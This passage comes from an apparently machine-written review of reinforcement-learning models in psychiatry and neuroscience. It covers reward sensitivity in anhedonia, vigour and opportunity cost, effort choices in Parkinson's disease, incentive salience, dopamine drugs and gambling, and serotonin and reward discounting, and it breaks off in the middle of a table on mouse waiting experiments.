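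Pooling the studies has not settled which model parameters differ in patients. *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals* (Pike and Robinson, 2022) covered 27 studies with 3,085 participants, and no parameter appeared in all of them. A conventional meta-analysis found only that β was lower in patients, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Pike and Robinson then used each participant's fitted model to simulate choices on five standard tasks, and fitted a common set of models to those choices. In this second analysis, the difference in β nearly disappeared, but patients had higher learning rates for punishment, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and very slightly lower ones for reward.

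The simulations put the studies on a common scale, but they can't correct a poor estimate in the original study, because the simulated choices carry the same error. The procedure also recovered differences in sensitivity poorly, so not finding a difference is weak evidence that none exists. The patients had a range of mood and anxiety disorders, which could have diluted an effect specific to anhedonia.

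In *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task*, Ramaswamy, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) tested anhedonia more directly. They screened 1,000 people online and compared 111 who scored high on two anhedonia questionnaires with 95 who scored low. Participants chose 200 times among three options, each with its own drifting chances of a win and of a loss. The researchers expected the anhedonic group to be less sensitive to reward, but its average reward sensitivity was slightly higher (5.9 against 5.5). None of the four learning rates and sensitivities differed reliably between the groups. The data were three to six times more probable if the groups were the same than if they differed.

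A poor measure of sensitivity probably doesn't explain this result. When Ramaswamy and colleagues simulated data with known reward sensitivities, fitting the model recovered them almost perfectly. Including losses also helped distinguish anhedonia, which should mainly affect sensitivity to wins, from noisier choice, which would lower sensitivity to both wins and losses. But the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, and its volunteers may have been less ill than the patients in the other studies. The researchers did not ask about diagnoses or medication.

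The choice of task probably explains a good deal of the disagreement. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of depression by Halahakoon and colleagues in which the largest impairment was in reward bias, which the mouth task measures. It was 0.64 standard deviations, compared with 0.35 for reinforcement learning. In the mouth task the odds stay fixed and reward only has to bias uncertain judgements, while the three-armed task requires constant relearning. Low reward sensitivity is a reasonable model of the weak bias in the mouth task, but the evidence does not support treating it as a general signature of anhedonia.

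### How fast is it worth acting?

All these tasks demand an answer on every trial, so they are a poor place to look for a failure to get started. Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, modelled animals that can respond whenever they like. The animal chooses an action and also its latency τ, the time it takes over it. Acting fast is effortful, which the model represents with a cost of C/τ. Acting slowly uses up time in which the animal could have been earning rewards at its average rate R, so it has an opportunity cost of τR. The total is

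cost = C/τ + τR

The slope of this curve is −C/τ² + R. It is zero at the lowest point, so the best latency is

τ = √(C/R)

If C is 8 and R is 2 points a second, the animal should take 2 seconds. If R falls to 1, it should take 2.83 seconds, or 41% longer. R would have to fall to 0.5, a quarter of its original value, for the latency to double. Doubling C slows the animal as much as halving R, so we can't tell from slowness alone whether acting has become harder or rewards have become scarcer.

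Niv and colleagues theorize that background dopamine signals the average reward rate, and they link this signal to the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. The same average applies to every action, so when the average falls, the animal should slow down at everything, including actions whose own rewards have not changed. Too little dopamine would then make an animal behave as though rewards were scarce. This would explain general sluggishness without any loss of pleasure or any fault in learning the value of actions.

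Experiments on people give the idea partial support. In *Opportunity cost determines free-operant action initiation latency and predicts apathy*, participants chose when to act while the price of fish and the richness of the environment varied. Opportunity cost determined how quickly they began and predicted apathy. But *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016), a study of healthy volunteers, challenges the proposed role of dopamine. If dopamine changes vigour in some other way, perhaps by lowering C, the formula could still describe behaviour correctly even though it is wrong about dopamine. Reaction times in the three-armed task did not fit the simple account either. Anhedonic participants, for whom rewards should have seemed smaller, responded faster than the others (466 versus 540 milliseconds). Ramaswamy and colleagues had not predicted this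 and treat it as exploratory.

Herz and Brown (2023) point out in *Moving, fast and slow* that very slow movements waste energy because the body uses it for as long as the movement lasts. The term C/τ doesn't include this energy use. Also including a penalty of b per second changes the best latency to √(C/(R + b)). If b equals the original R, halving R lengthens the best latency by only 15%.

Slowness and apathy can also occur separately in Parkinson's disease, where slow movement is the defining symptom. Herz and Brown describe an experiment in which Le Bouc and colleagues had patients squeeze a grip for money. In the best-fitting model, dopamine medication affected both reward sensitivity and how quickly the muscles built up force. Lower reward sensitivity was associated with apathy, and slower build-up of force with slowness of movement. A model that represents motivation only as speed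 would also miss the apathy of some patients who lose interest in their hobbies after deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes in the basal ganglia, even though their movement improves.

### Accepting or refusing effort

Researchers can study apathy more directly by offering people a reward for a certain effort and letting them refuse. Costello, Yamamori and colleagues (2025), in *Impaired reward sensitivity in Parkinson's depression is unresponsive to dopamine treatment*, used a game in which the reward is 3, 6, 9 or 12 apples, worth money, and the effort is a squeeze at 20% to 80% of the person's maximum force. Their model gives each offer the value

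V = b + σr − ηe

where r is the number of apples, e is the effort and η is the effort sensitivity. The accept bias b is the person's tendency to say yes whatever the offer. The probability of accepting is 1/(1 + exp(−V)).

The table compares an agent with b = 0, σ = 0.5 and η = 5 to three less willing agents, each of which differs from it in one parameter.

| Agent | 12 apples, 20% effort | 3 apples, 20% effort | 12 apples, 80% effort |
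|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Reward sensitivity halved | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Effort sensitivity raised to 8.75 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Accept bias lowered to −3 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.27 |

All three agents accept 12 apples for a hard squeeze equally often, so that choice can show that an agent is impaired but not how. Their responses to easy offers differ. An agent that is too sensitive to effort still accepts a large reward for a light squeeze, while an agent with a low accept bias refuses almost every small reward.

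Le Heron and colleagues made offers of this kind to patients with Parkinson's disease, with and without apathy, on and off dopamine medication. According to Herz and Brown, apathy mainly reduced acceptance of small rewards, whereas medication increased acceptance of large rewards that took a lot of effort. OpAL would predict the medication effect, because the dopamine balance matters most when benefits and costs are both large. Apathy looks more like a constant deduction from every offer, as in a lower accept bias, which would matter most for offers that were barely worth taking. Researchers have usually interpreted the apathy result as a weaker response to reward, but in this linear model a lower σ reduces the value of the largest rewards most.

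Costello and colleagues tested 31 patients with both Parkinson's disease and depression, 31 with Parkinson's disease alone, 34 people with depression alone and 29 healthy people. Those with both conditions had markedly lower reward sensitivity than every other group, while effort sensitivity and accept bias did not differ. Most of the patients with Parkinson's disease did the task twice, once on their usual medication and once after at least ten hours without it. Medication raised reward sensitivity in patients without depression but had almost no effect in those with depression. If low reward sensitivity simply meant too little dopamine, medication should have raised it in both groups.

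This conclusion depends on the model correctly separating the parameters' effects on choices. The depressed patients accepted fewer offers on medication than off it, and larger rewards increased their acceptance less when they were on medication. In the model, that change comes from the other two parameters, although the estimated change in effort sensitivity was not statistically significant. The result for depression alone also differed from that in Huys and colleagues' analysis. People with depression but no Parkinson's disease accepted fewer offers than healthy people, but the size of the reward influenced their choices about as much.

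In *Impaired value-based decision-making in Parkinson's disease apathy*, Gilmour, Mackenzie and colleagues (2024) studied how apathetic patients choose when effort plays no part. Their 75 participants chose 300 times among four options whose payouts drifted. Patients with apathy picked the best option 54% of the time, compared with 64% for other patients and 65% for healthy people. Patients with apathy also had a lower fitted β, and 23% of their choices were random exploration, compared with 15% for the other patients.

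The apathetic patients answered as quickly as the others and missed no more trials, so they were not ignoring the task. Brain scans showed no difference in prediction-error signals that could explain their apathy. The patients may therefore have learned the values but made too little use of them. Gilmour and colleagues call β the reward sensitivity parameter because it multiplies the learned values, so their result is compatible with the effort studies. But the apathetic group also had more depressive symptoms, and the task could not measure reluctance to start because everyone had to respond within 1.5 seconds.

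Other chemicals can produce similar behaviour. *Neurochemical drivers of effort* (Periche-Tomas, Husain and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that gave rats the choice Salamone and colleagues used, between working for tastier food and eating free chow. Stimulating adenosine A2A receptors in the nucleus accumbens shifts the rats towards chow, as haloperidol does, and drugs that block these receptors can reverse haloperidol's effect.

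The effect of a dopamine drug also depends on the dose and the length of treatment. A single small dose of pramipexole slowed learning in Huys and colleagues' data. Periche-Tomas and colleagues report that two weeks of the drug made healthy people more vigorous in an eye-movement task and improved their choices about rewards, apparently because the values they had learned faded less. In a large trial of patients with treatment-resistant depression, adding pramipexole to their existing treatment relieved symptoms more than adding a placebo did, but the symptom scales did not measure motivation separately from other symptoms.

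### Wanting and liking

The models so far use one number, σ, for how much a reward is worth to someone. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) argue in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* that the brain treats two aspects of this value, liking and wanting, separately. Liking is the pleasure of receiving a reward. Wanting, or incentive salience, is the pull that a reward or a cue for it exerts. In addiction, on this theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system over-responsive, so a cue can trigger intense wanting for a drug that the person no longer enjoys much and does not expect to enjoy.

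In the basic learner, the value of a cue changes only after a new outcome. Zhang and colleagues wanted a model in which it could change at once, so they added a factor κ for the animal's bodily state:

wanting = κr + γV(next)

Here r is the learned value of the reward that a cue immediately signals, and γV(next) is the discounted value of whatever follows. If the animal is in the same state as when it learned, κ is 1 and the equation gives the ordinary learned value. Hunger or a stimulant drug raises κ above 1, and being full lowers it. Each kind of reward has its own κ, which is why salt deprivation makes an animal want salt and not sugar.

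Zhang and colleagues tested this in rats that had learned that a first cue was followed by a second, and the second by sugar. They recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, an area that receives signals from the nucleus accumbens. Amphetamine increased the response especially to the second cue, as did an earlier course of the drug that had sensitised the dopamine system. The equation predicts this because κ multiplies only the immediate reward. With r = 1 and γ = 0.9, raising κ from 1 to 2 doubles the value of the second cue and leaves the first at 0.9.

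Another experiment used a tone that predicted a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea. The neurons barely responded to this tone until the researchers used drugs to make the rats sodium-deficient, a state they had never experienced. The salt tone then evoked at least as much firing as a tone for sugar, although the rats had not tasted salt again. A learner that relies on stored values could not have increased its response to the tone without tasting the salt again.

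Multiplying a negative r by a positive κ cannot make it positive, so Zhang and colleagues used r + log κ instead of κr for such reversals. When κ is 3, a salt value of −1 becomes about +0.1. Smith and Read (2018), in *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models*, argue that the formula need not change if the animal values several features of the reward separately. In their example, strong salt water scores 1 for relieving a need for salt and −1 for the danger of too much, while moderate salt water scores 0.5 and 0. With weights of 2 for the danger and 1 for the need, the strong solution is worth −1 and the moderate one 0.5. Raising the weight of the need to 3 makes them worth 1 and 1.5, so both become attractive and the moderate one remains better. This version is more principled, but it has more weights to estimate.

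Choices mainly reflect wanting, so Huys and colleagues place their σ under wanting, although they suggest that a weaker experience of pleasure may have lowered it. Splitting σ in two shows why choices make wanting and pleasure hard to separate. Let L be the pleasure that a reward gives, which determines what the agent learns, and let W be how strongly the learned value drives choice. Once learning has settled, halving L has the same effect as halving W, just as halving σ has the same effect as halving β.

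A fall in W changes choices immediately, whereas a fall in L changes them only as new, less enjoyable outcomes bring the stored values down. With α = 0.1, ten plays move those values about 65% of the way to their new level. Intervening only after learning, as Shiner and colleagues did with medication, could therefore distinguish a fall in W from a fall in L, though it would still not measure pleasure directly.

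Asking people about pleasure also gives confusing results. Huys and colleagues cite several studies in which anhedonia scores were unrelated to how pleasant people found sugar water, and another in which depressed people reacted more strongly than others to good events in daily life. They suggest using drugs to test whether σ reflects liking. Liking appears to depend on opioid signalling in the nucleus accumbens, so if σ does reflect it, opioid drugs should change σ more than the learning rate.

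A brain emulation would show the same delay. If an error reduced the emulation's liking but left its learned values and wanting intact, the emulated person would at first make the same choices as the original, and would lose interest in old pleasures only after trying them again.

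## Can the models explain why dopamine drugs make some people take more risks?

The drugs that treat slow movement in Parkinson's disease can increase motivation too much. Some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, and some lose their savings or their marriages. Doctors call these problems impulse control disorders. Dopamine agonists, drugs such as pramipexole that stimulate dopamine receptors directly, are the main suspected cause. Levodopa, the other main treatment, is converted into dopamine by the brain.

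Raising dopamine in a model can easily produce more risk-taking, but it is harder to identify which of several possible mechanisms is at work and to explain why many patients on the same drugs don't start taking more risks.

### Who develops these disorders

Estimates of how common impulse control disorders are depend heavily on what researchers count. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) used one question from a general rating scale. Of 253 patients in Luxembourg who took dopamine agonists, 15.4% had an impulse control problem, compared with 6.9% of 217 who did not take them. A Spanish study that used a dedicated questionnaire, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, found the disorders in 12.7% of 613 patients and in 1.6% of 179 people without Parkinson's. The risk rose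 with the dose of agonist.

A European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, also counted compulsive hobbies and overuse of medication, and about 45% of patients had at least one such behaviour. Binge eating (23%) was much more common than gambling (4%). *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Scanferla and Djamshidian, 2026) gives a prevalence range of 15% to 40% and cites a study in which 46% of patients developed an impulse control disorder within five years.

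Parkinson's disease alone does not seem to raise the risk. According to *Dopamine and reward hypersensitivity in Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorder*, these behaviours are no more common in newly diagnosed patients than in healthy people. Patients are most at risk if they had an impulsive personality or a similar disorder before they fell ill, or if they developed Parkinson's young, although Binck and colleagues found that age made little difference. Gambling and compulsive sexual behaviour are more common in men, and compulsive shopping in women.

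Doctors stop the agonist where they can, and Mikhael and Bogacz cite evidence that patients' compulsive gambling can disappear when they come off medication. Scanferla and Djamshidian describe an extreme case, a man whom police arrested for maiming and killing dozens of cats after he started taking the agonist ropinirole. He stopped harming cats when he stopped taking the drug. In the European survey, most of the behaviours were less common among people who had stopped taking agonists than among those still taking them. The survey can't show how many people recovered, or how fast, because it compared different people.

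The "dopamine overdose" hypothesis is one explanation for why only some patients are affected. Parkinson's disease destroys the dopamine supply to the dorsal striatum first and leaves the ventral striatum relatively well supplied. A dose that restores movement may therefore be too much for the ventral striatum, especially in patients with little damage there. In a post-mortem study that Scanferla and Djamshidian cite, patients with impulse control disorders had less of the disease's characteristic damage in the nucleus accumbens, which fits this account. The hypothesis identifies where dopamine may be too high, but does not explain how the excess affects decisions.

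### Four ways to get a gambler

In OpAL, a higher dopamine balance, D, makes benefits count for more than costs at the time of choice. If we treat a possible win as the benefit and a possible loss as the cost, raising D has the same effect as multiplying the loss by

λ = (1 − D)/(1 + D)

At D = 0, λ is 1, and the agent turns down a coin flip between winning 8 and losing 10. At D = 0.2, λ falls to 0.67, so the loss of 10 counts as only 6.7 and the agent accepts the bet.

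A drug could instead distort what people learn. Suppose the basic learner corrects its expectation V at a rate α₊ when the outcome is better than expected and at a different rate α₋ when it is worse. It plays a machine that pays 1 with probability p and otherwise nothing. A win raises V by α₊(1 − V), and a miss lowers it by α₋V. The average change per play is therefore

pα₊(1 − V) − (1 − p)α₋V

V drifts until the two terms cancel, and then fluctuates around that point. Setting the expression to zero and solving for V gives

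V = pα₊ / [pα₊ + (1 − p)α₋]

If the rates are equal, they cancel out and V = p, the correct value. But if p = 0.5, α₊ = 0.3 and α₋ = 0.1, V is 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. The learner then values an even gamble at 50% more than it is worth, and prefers it to a certain 0.6. It values the certain 0.6 correctly, because when the payout never varies, the error shrinks to zero whatever the rates are. The learner overvalues long shots by an even larger proportion: with the same rates, it values a machine that pays out one time in ten at 0.25, two and a half times its real value.

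This kind of mistake would outlast the drug. If both learning rates return to 0.1 when the patient stops taking it, the learned value of the even gamble falls from 0.75 only as the patient plays again, and it still averages 0.59 after ten more plays. A patient who stopped gambling would not unlearn the mistake at all. The speed of recovery could therefore help distinguish distorted learning from an effect on choice, which should fade as the drug leaves the body.

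The other two candidates are easiest to see in the model that Rigoli, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine Increases a Value-Independent Gambling Propensity*, fitted to choices between a sure amount A and an even chance of 2A or nothing. Leaving out a term for context, the value of the gamble is

V(gamble) = A + cA² + μ

The two options have the same average, A, and the gamble has variance A². The constant c describes the curvature of utility. If c is positive, utility rises more than proportionally with the amount, and the person likes variance. μ is a bias towards gambling that does not depend on the amounts. Starting from indifference, raising μ by 0.2 increases the chance of gambling from 50% to 55% whatever the stake. Raising c by 0.02 barely changes the chance when A is £1, but increases it to 67% when A is £6.

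The mechanisms therefore make different predictions for experiments:

| What the drug changes | Does the person need experience of the outcomes? | Effect as stakes grow | Gambles that involve only losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of benefits against costs | No | Grows | More gambling, if the sure loss is the reference point |
| Learning from gains and disappointments | Yes | Grows | More gambling |
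| Pull towards possible gains | No | Stays the same | No change |
| Curvature of utility | No | Usually grows | Depends on the curve for losses |

Distorted learning encourages gambles on losses because escaping a loss is better than expected. With the rates above, the learner comes to expect an average loss of only 0.25 from an even chance of losing 1 or nothing, so it prefers that gamble to a certain loss of 0.5.

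### Levodopa in healthy volunteers

The Society for Neuroscience's *High Levels of Dopamine May Lead to Increased Risk-Taking* (2015) summarises an experiment led by Robb Rutledge that tested several of these predictions at once. Thirty healthy adults did a gambling task twice, once on levodopa and once on a placebo. On some trials they chose between a small certain reward and a gamble with an even chance of a larger reward or nothing. On others they chose between a small certain loss and a gamble with an even chance of a larger loss or nothing.

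On levodopa, participants gambled more often for gains but not when they stood to lose. The increase was the same regardless of how much the possible prize exceeded the safe reward. A constant pull towards possible gains predicts this pattern. Altered curvature should have had a greater effect for larger prizes. Distorted learning is also a poor fit, because there was little to learn when the chances were always even, and it should have affected gambles on losses too.

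A simple increase in D also does not easily explain the result. Jaskir and Frank report that OpAL* can reproduce an effect limited to gains. Their gambling simulations measure outcomes against the sure amount, so winning counts in favour of the gamble and missing the sure amount counts against it. By that measure, a fixed rise in D would favour gambles between losses just as much as gambles between gains. D presumably has to rise only when the prospects are good, as it can in OpAL*. Petzold, Kienast and colleagues (2019), in *Baseline impulsivity may moderate L-DOPA effects on value-based decision-making*, add that 150 mg of the drug did not change choices about mixed gambles either. These gambles offer a win against a loss, so they ought to show a change in the weight of losses most clearly.

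The participants also rated their happiness. On the placebo they were happier after large wins than small ones, but on levodopa small wins made them as happy as large ones. The researchers speculate that the drug made small and large rewards trigger the release of similar amounts of dopamine.

Rigoli and colleagues followed this up by giving 32 volunteers the double-or-nothing choices described above, 560 per session. All the gambles were for gains, and the two options always had the same average payoff. Levodopa did not increase gambling in the group as a whole, but it did in the lighter half, who received more of the drug per kilogram. Their increase did not depend on the stake. Recent outcomes had no detectable influence on choices, which rules out distorted learning as the cause in this task.

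However, their title claims more than the fitted model supports. The drug had no significant effect on μ, overall or in combination with body weight. The evidence for a constant pull comes from the raw percentage of gambles and the lack of any sign that the drug's effect grew with the stake.

Other studies make it doubtful that levodopa has a general effect at all:

- Symmonds, Wright and colleagues (2013), in *Assaying the Effect of Levodopa on the Evaluation of Risk*, gave 100 mg to two groups of 20 and showed them no outcomes. Attitudes to variance did not change systematically, and neither did attitudes to skew, meaning whether the unusual outcome is a large win or a large loss.
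- Petzold and colleagues tested 87 people with a larger dose, 150 mg plus a booster of 75 mg. They found no overall effect on gambles for gains, gambles on losses, mixed gambles or choices about delay.
- *Dopamine Receptor D4 Polymorphism Predicts the Effect of L-DOPA on Gambling Behavior* describes the largest experiment, in which 200 men took 300 mg of levodopa or a placebo. The drug increased gambling only in carriers of one variant of a dopamine receptor gene.

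Of these five papers, only Rutledge's reports that levodopa increased gambling in the whole group. The others report either no effect or an effect in a subgroup, and the subgroup differs each time (people with lower body weight, less impulsive people, carriers of a gene variant). Some of these subgroup effects are probably due to chance. Petzold and colleagues did predict that impulsivity would matter, but in the full sample it mattered in only one of four tasks, where the result was barely significant (p = 0.047).

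Levodopa made the more impulsive volunteers less inclined to gamble for gains, whereas impulsive patients are the most at risk on agonists. This also makes the effect hard to extend to patients. Petzold and colleagues explain their result with an inverted U, in which both too little and too much dopamine make people impulsive. Patients could then be at risk because the drug raises their dopamine past the top of the curve, but such a curve can fit almost any result unless researchers measure each person's baseline dopamine.

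### Rats that like to gamble

Rat experiments by Zalocusky, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2016), reported in *Nucleus accumbens D2R cells signal prior outcomes and control risky decision-making*, come closer to identifying a mechanism. One lever always gave 50 microlitres of sugar water. The other gave 10 microlitres 75% of the time and 170 microlitres 25% of the time, which also averages 50. A learner with the unequal learning rates used above (0.3 and 0.1) would value the risky lever at 90 microlitres.

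Most rats preferred the safe lever, but a minority consistently preferred the risky one. The risk-preferring rats responded to big wins much as the cautious rats did, but they responded less to a disappointing 10-microlitre reward, after which cautious rats tended to switch to the safe lever. Pramipexole weakened rats' response to disappointment and made them choose the risky lever more often, especially at higher doses. The drug worked when the researchers infused it into the nucleus accumbens but not into the orbitofrontal cortex. A drug that stimulates D1 receptors had no reliable effect.

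Zalocusky and colleagues then recorded from neurons with D2 receptors in the accumbens. In the second before each choice, these neurons were more active if the rat's last gamble had turned out badly, and more active if the rat was about to play safe. Across only six rats, the size of this after-loss signal accounted for 86% of the variation in how much they gambled. The light stimulation that made risk-prone rats cautious came during that same second, and it worked even on scattered trials. Stimulating the neurons when the outcome arrived had much less effect.

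The timing suggests that the D2 neurons affect how heavily the rat weighs costs when it chooses. If they mattered mainly because they taught the rat to avoid the risky lever, stimulating them at the outcome should have worked better. But the cost they signal is the memory of a recent disappointing outcome, so learning from losses and weighing them are less separate here than in the table above. The cautious rats' lack of response fits OpAL*, but they also had less room to become more cautious.

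The D1 drug's lack of effect is harder to explain. Mikhael and Bogacz fitted their model to another experiment, in which rats chose between one certain food pellet and a chance of four. Drugs that stimulated either D1 or D2 receptors increased gambling in that experiment. The odds of winning varied, so the risky lever was sometimes better and sometimes worse than the safe one, whereas Zalocusky's two levers always gave the same average reward.

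### Patients with and without the disorders

If dopamine agonists lead to gambling by making people learn too much from wins, affected patients on medication should learn more from good outcomes and less from bad ones. Djamshidian, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2012) found the opposite in *Effects of Dopamine on Sensitivity to Social Bias in Parkinson's Disease*, which compared 26 patients who had impulsive or compulsive behaviours with 27 who did not. The impulsive patients learned more from negative feedback and less from positive feedback when on medication, and this pattern reversed when they were off it. The task mainly tested whether emotion biases decisions, so it may not have been the best measure of learning, but the result counts against the simplest version of the learning account.

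*Dopamine Agonist Increases Risk Taking but Blunts Reward-Related Brain Activity* (Riba, Krämer and colleagues, 2008) adds to the doubt. Pramipexole made healthy volunteers choose riskier lotteries, but their midbrain and part of their basal ganglia responded less than usual to unexpectedly large wins. An exaggerated prediction error for gains should have strengthened that response. Riba and colleagues suggest that people on the drug seek larger rewards to make up for the weak response.

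A pull towards reward fits the patients' behaviour better. *Pavlovian bias in Parkinson's disease* measured how readily patients act when a reward is on offer, even if acting is the wrong response. The researchers told patients the rules and outcomes in advance, so they had nothing to learn. In two cohorts, more impulsive patients had a stronger bias towards acting for reward. Scanferla and Djamshidian review brain scans showing that patients with impulse control disorders release more dopamine in the ventral striatum when they see reward cues. That resembles the excessive wanting in Zhang and colleagues' model.

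These comparisons can't show that the bias causes the disorder, since impulsive patients may differ in many other ways. Brain stimulation provides better evidence of cause. In *Dynamic risk control by human nucleus accumbens*, Nachev et al. studied a few psychiatric patients who had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens as a treatment. Switching on the current shifted their choices towards risk, an effect that is hard to attribute to months of distorted learning.

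Some of the drugs' effects may have little to do with how people value risk. In *Dopamine regulates decision thresholds in human reinforcement learning in males*, Chakroun, Wiehler and colleagues gave 31 men levodopa and haloperidol and argue that dopamine regulates how much evidence people gather before choosing. A patient who decides too early would look impulsive in daily life even if their attitudes to gains and losses were ordinary.

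The evidence favours an effect at the time of choice, either a pull towards possible gains, which the human experiments support, or a lower weight on recent disappointments, which the rat experiments support. There is little evidence for altered curvature. Distorted learning does not explain the laboratory results, but those mostly come from a single dose, whereas compulsive gambling develops over months of real wins and losses. Distorted learning could still turn a stronger pull towards gains into a habit that persists for a while after the drug has gone.

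### Dopamine neurons that differ in optimism

So far each agent has had one pair of learning rates, but in distributional reinforcement learning every dopamine neuron has its own pair. A neuron with a high α₊ and a low α₋ settles on an optimistic value, and one with the opposite rates settles on a pessimistic value. The formula derived above gives the value for each neuron.

| Chance that the machine pays 1 | Pessimistic (α₊ = 0.1, α₋ = 0.3) | Neutral (both 0.2) | Optimistic (α₊ = 0.3, α₋ = 0.1) | Average of the three |
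|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

If a machine always pays 0.5, all three neurons learn the value 0.5. For the even gamble they learn different values, and the brain can use this spread to detect that the outcome varies. With enough neurons, the set of values describes the whole distribution of rewards and not just its average. The theory predicts that, in recordings made after training on the even gamble, an unusual payout of 0.6 will produce a positive prediction error in the pessimistic neuron (+0.35) and a negative one in the optimistic neuron (−0.15).

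Some recent work supports the idea that the brain stores distributions. Neuroscience News' *Brain’s Hidden Circuitry for Risk and Reward Uncovered* describes Harvard research in which two groups of brain cells together represented the full range of rewards that a decision might bring, not just the average. This doesn't explain how a dopamine drug would change the part of the distribution that drives a choice, which a theory of impulse control disorders would need to do.

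Mikhael and Bogacz's model also tracks variability, but with one number, G + N. A machine that pays 10% of the time and one that pays 90% of the time have the same spread around their averages, so in a model that tracks only the average and the spread, extra dopamine makes both more attractive by the same amount. The three neurons in the table treat the two machines differently. If the agent averages the neurons' values, it overvalues the 10% machine (0.13 instead of 0.10) and undervalues the 90% machine (0.87 instead of 0.90).

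A researcher who tested this agent on even gambles would conclude that it was neutral about risk. But the same agent would buy lottery tickets and turn down good bets, and no single risk parameter could describe both behaviors. A drug that acted mainly on the optimistic neurons could change the agent's willingness to take long shots far more than its willingness to take safe bets.

Human data also suggest that "risk attitude" is more than one thing. In Petzold and colleagues' study, people's scores on the tasks for gains, losses, mixed gambles and delay were at most weakly correlated (0.29 or less). Rigoli and colleagues found that how often people gambled was unrelated to whether they preferred to gamble for large or small amounts.

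For a brain emulation, how much dopamine neurons vary in optimism could matter as much as their average optimism. If the distributional theory is right, an emulation that gave every dopamine neuron the same neutral learning rates would treat an even gamble as the original person did but lose that person's taste for long shots.

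## Does serotonin set how much people value later rewards?

A person who always takes the money now may just care less about later rewards, and have no special taste for risk or winning. In the models, such a person has a low discount factor, γ. Doya proposed that serotonin raises γ.

A small change in γ can reverse a choice. Suppose an agent can choose between one unit of reward now and two units after ten steps. At γ = 0.90, the later reward is worth 2 × 0.90¹⁰, or 0.70, so the agent takes the single unit. At γ = 0.95, the later reward is worth 1.20, so the agent waits. The preference switches at a γ of about 0.933, where 2γ¹⁰ = 1.

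Because γ applies at every step, raising it by about 6% adds 72% to the value of a reward ten steps away and multiplies the value of one a hundred steps away by more than 200. But a modest error in γ changes only choices between options that are fairly close in value. If the later reward were five units, the agent would wait at either value of γ.

### Two discount curves

In this formula, each step of delay removes the same fraction of a reward's value, which makes the discounting exponential. The hyperbolic curve, 1/(1 + Kd), removes a large fraction at first and smaller fractions later. The two curves can predict different choices when an agent considers the same offer in advance.

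| Discounting | 1 unit at once, or 2 after ten steps | The same offer, seen 20 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 1 against 0.70 | 0.12 against 0.08 |
| Hyperbolic, K = 0.2 | 1 against 0.67 | 0.20 against 0.29 |

The exponential agent prefers the single unit at both times, because 20 extra steps reduce the value of both rewards by the same factor. The hyperbolic agent prefers the two units when both rewards are far off, but switches to the single unit as that reward gets close.

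No single γ describes someone who discounts hyperbolically. With K = 0.2, a reward keeps 83% of its value over the first step of delay, but 96% of its remaining value over the twenty-first. An experimenter who tested this person with short delays would therefore estimate a lower γ than one who used long delays.

### Lowering serotonin in people

The body makes serotonin from tryptophan, an amino acid in food. When volunteers drink a mixture of other amino acids, the tryptophan in their blood falls within hours, and researchers assume that their brains then make less serotonin.

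Schweighofer and colleagues (2008) used this method to compare healthy volunteers at low, normal and high serotonin. The volunteers chose between small rewards that came soon and larger ones that came later, and had to keep updating their estimates of what each was worth. At low serotonin they took the small reward more often, and their fitted discount rate was higher than at normal or high serotonin. Neither the speed of learning nor the randomness of choice differed significantly. This is good evidence for linking serotonin to discounting (γ) rather than to learning speed (α) or choice randomness (β), at least in this task.

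A year earlier, the same group had given 12 men a drink with no tryptophan, a normal amount or an excess (Tanaka, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2007, *Serotonin Differentially Regulates Short- and Long-Term Prediction of Rewards*). In a brain scanner, the men then chose between 0.8 ml of a soft drink soon and 3.2 ml later. The amount of tryptophan did not affect their choices.

Changing tryptophan levels did affect participants' brain activity. Tanaka and colleagues calculated the discounted value of the coming reward using six discount factors (γ), from 0.6 to 0.99, and looked for parts of the striatum whose activity correlated with each version. After the normal drink, activity correlated with low-γ versions towards the bottom of the striatum and high-γ versions towards the top. After the drink without tryptophan, they found correlations only for low γ, in the lower part. After the drink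 with excess tryptophan, they found correlations only for high γ, in the upper part. A hyperbolic model gave similar maps. The maps need replication because the study had 12 participants and did not correct for the number of locations tested.

If the brain uses several discount factors side by side, serotonin might change how much each one contributes. The agent's overall discounting would then be a weighted average of exponential curves, which is not itself exponential. For example, an agent that gives equal weight to a γ of 0.6 and a γ of 0.99 keeps about 80% of a reward's value over the first step of delay but 99% over the eleventh, because by then the component with the lower γ adds almost nothing to the total. A mixture of exponential curves can therefore look hyperbolic, and researchers could not tell from a single fitted γ which component had changed.

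### Mice that wait

Experiments on rodents provide most of the causal evidence. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* (Lan and Browning, 2022) cites an early study by Wogar and colleagues in which rats with damaged serotonin pathways were less willing than other rats to wait for a larger reward.

Doya's group in Okinawa then found that serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus became more active while rats waited for delayed rewards, and that inhibiting these neurons with a drug made rats give up too early. When the group used light to activate the neurons in mice, the mice waited about 30% longer.

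These results fit a higher γ, but those of a later experiment do not. In *Reward probability and timing uncertainty alter the effect of dorsal raphe serotonin*, Miyazaki, Miyazaki and colleagues (2018) varied the probability, size and timing of the food and measured how long mice waited on trials when no food came.

| Chance and size of reward | Delay when food came | Wait without stimulation | Wait with stimulation |
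|---|---|---|---|
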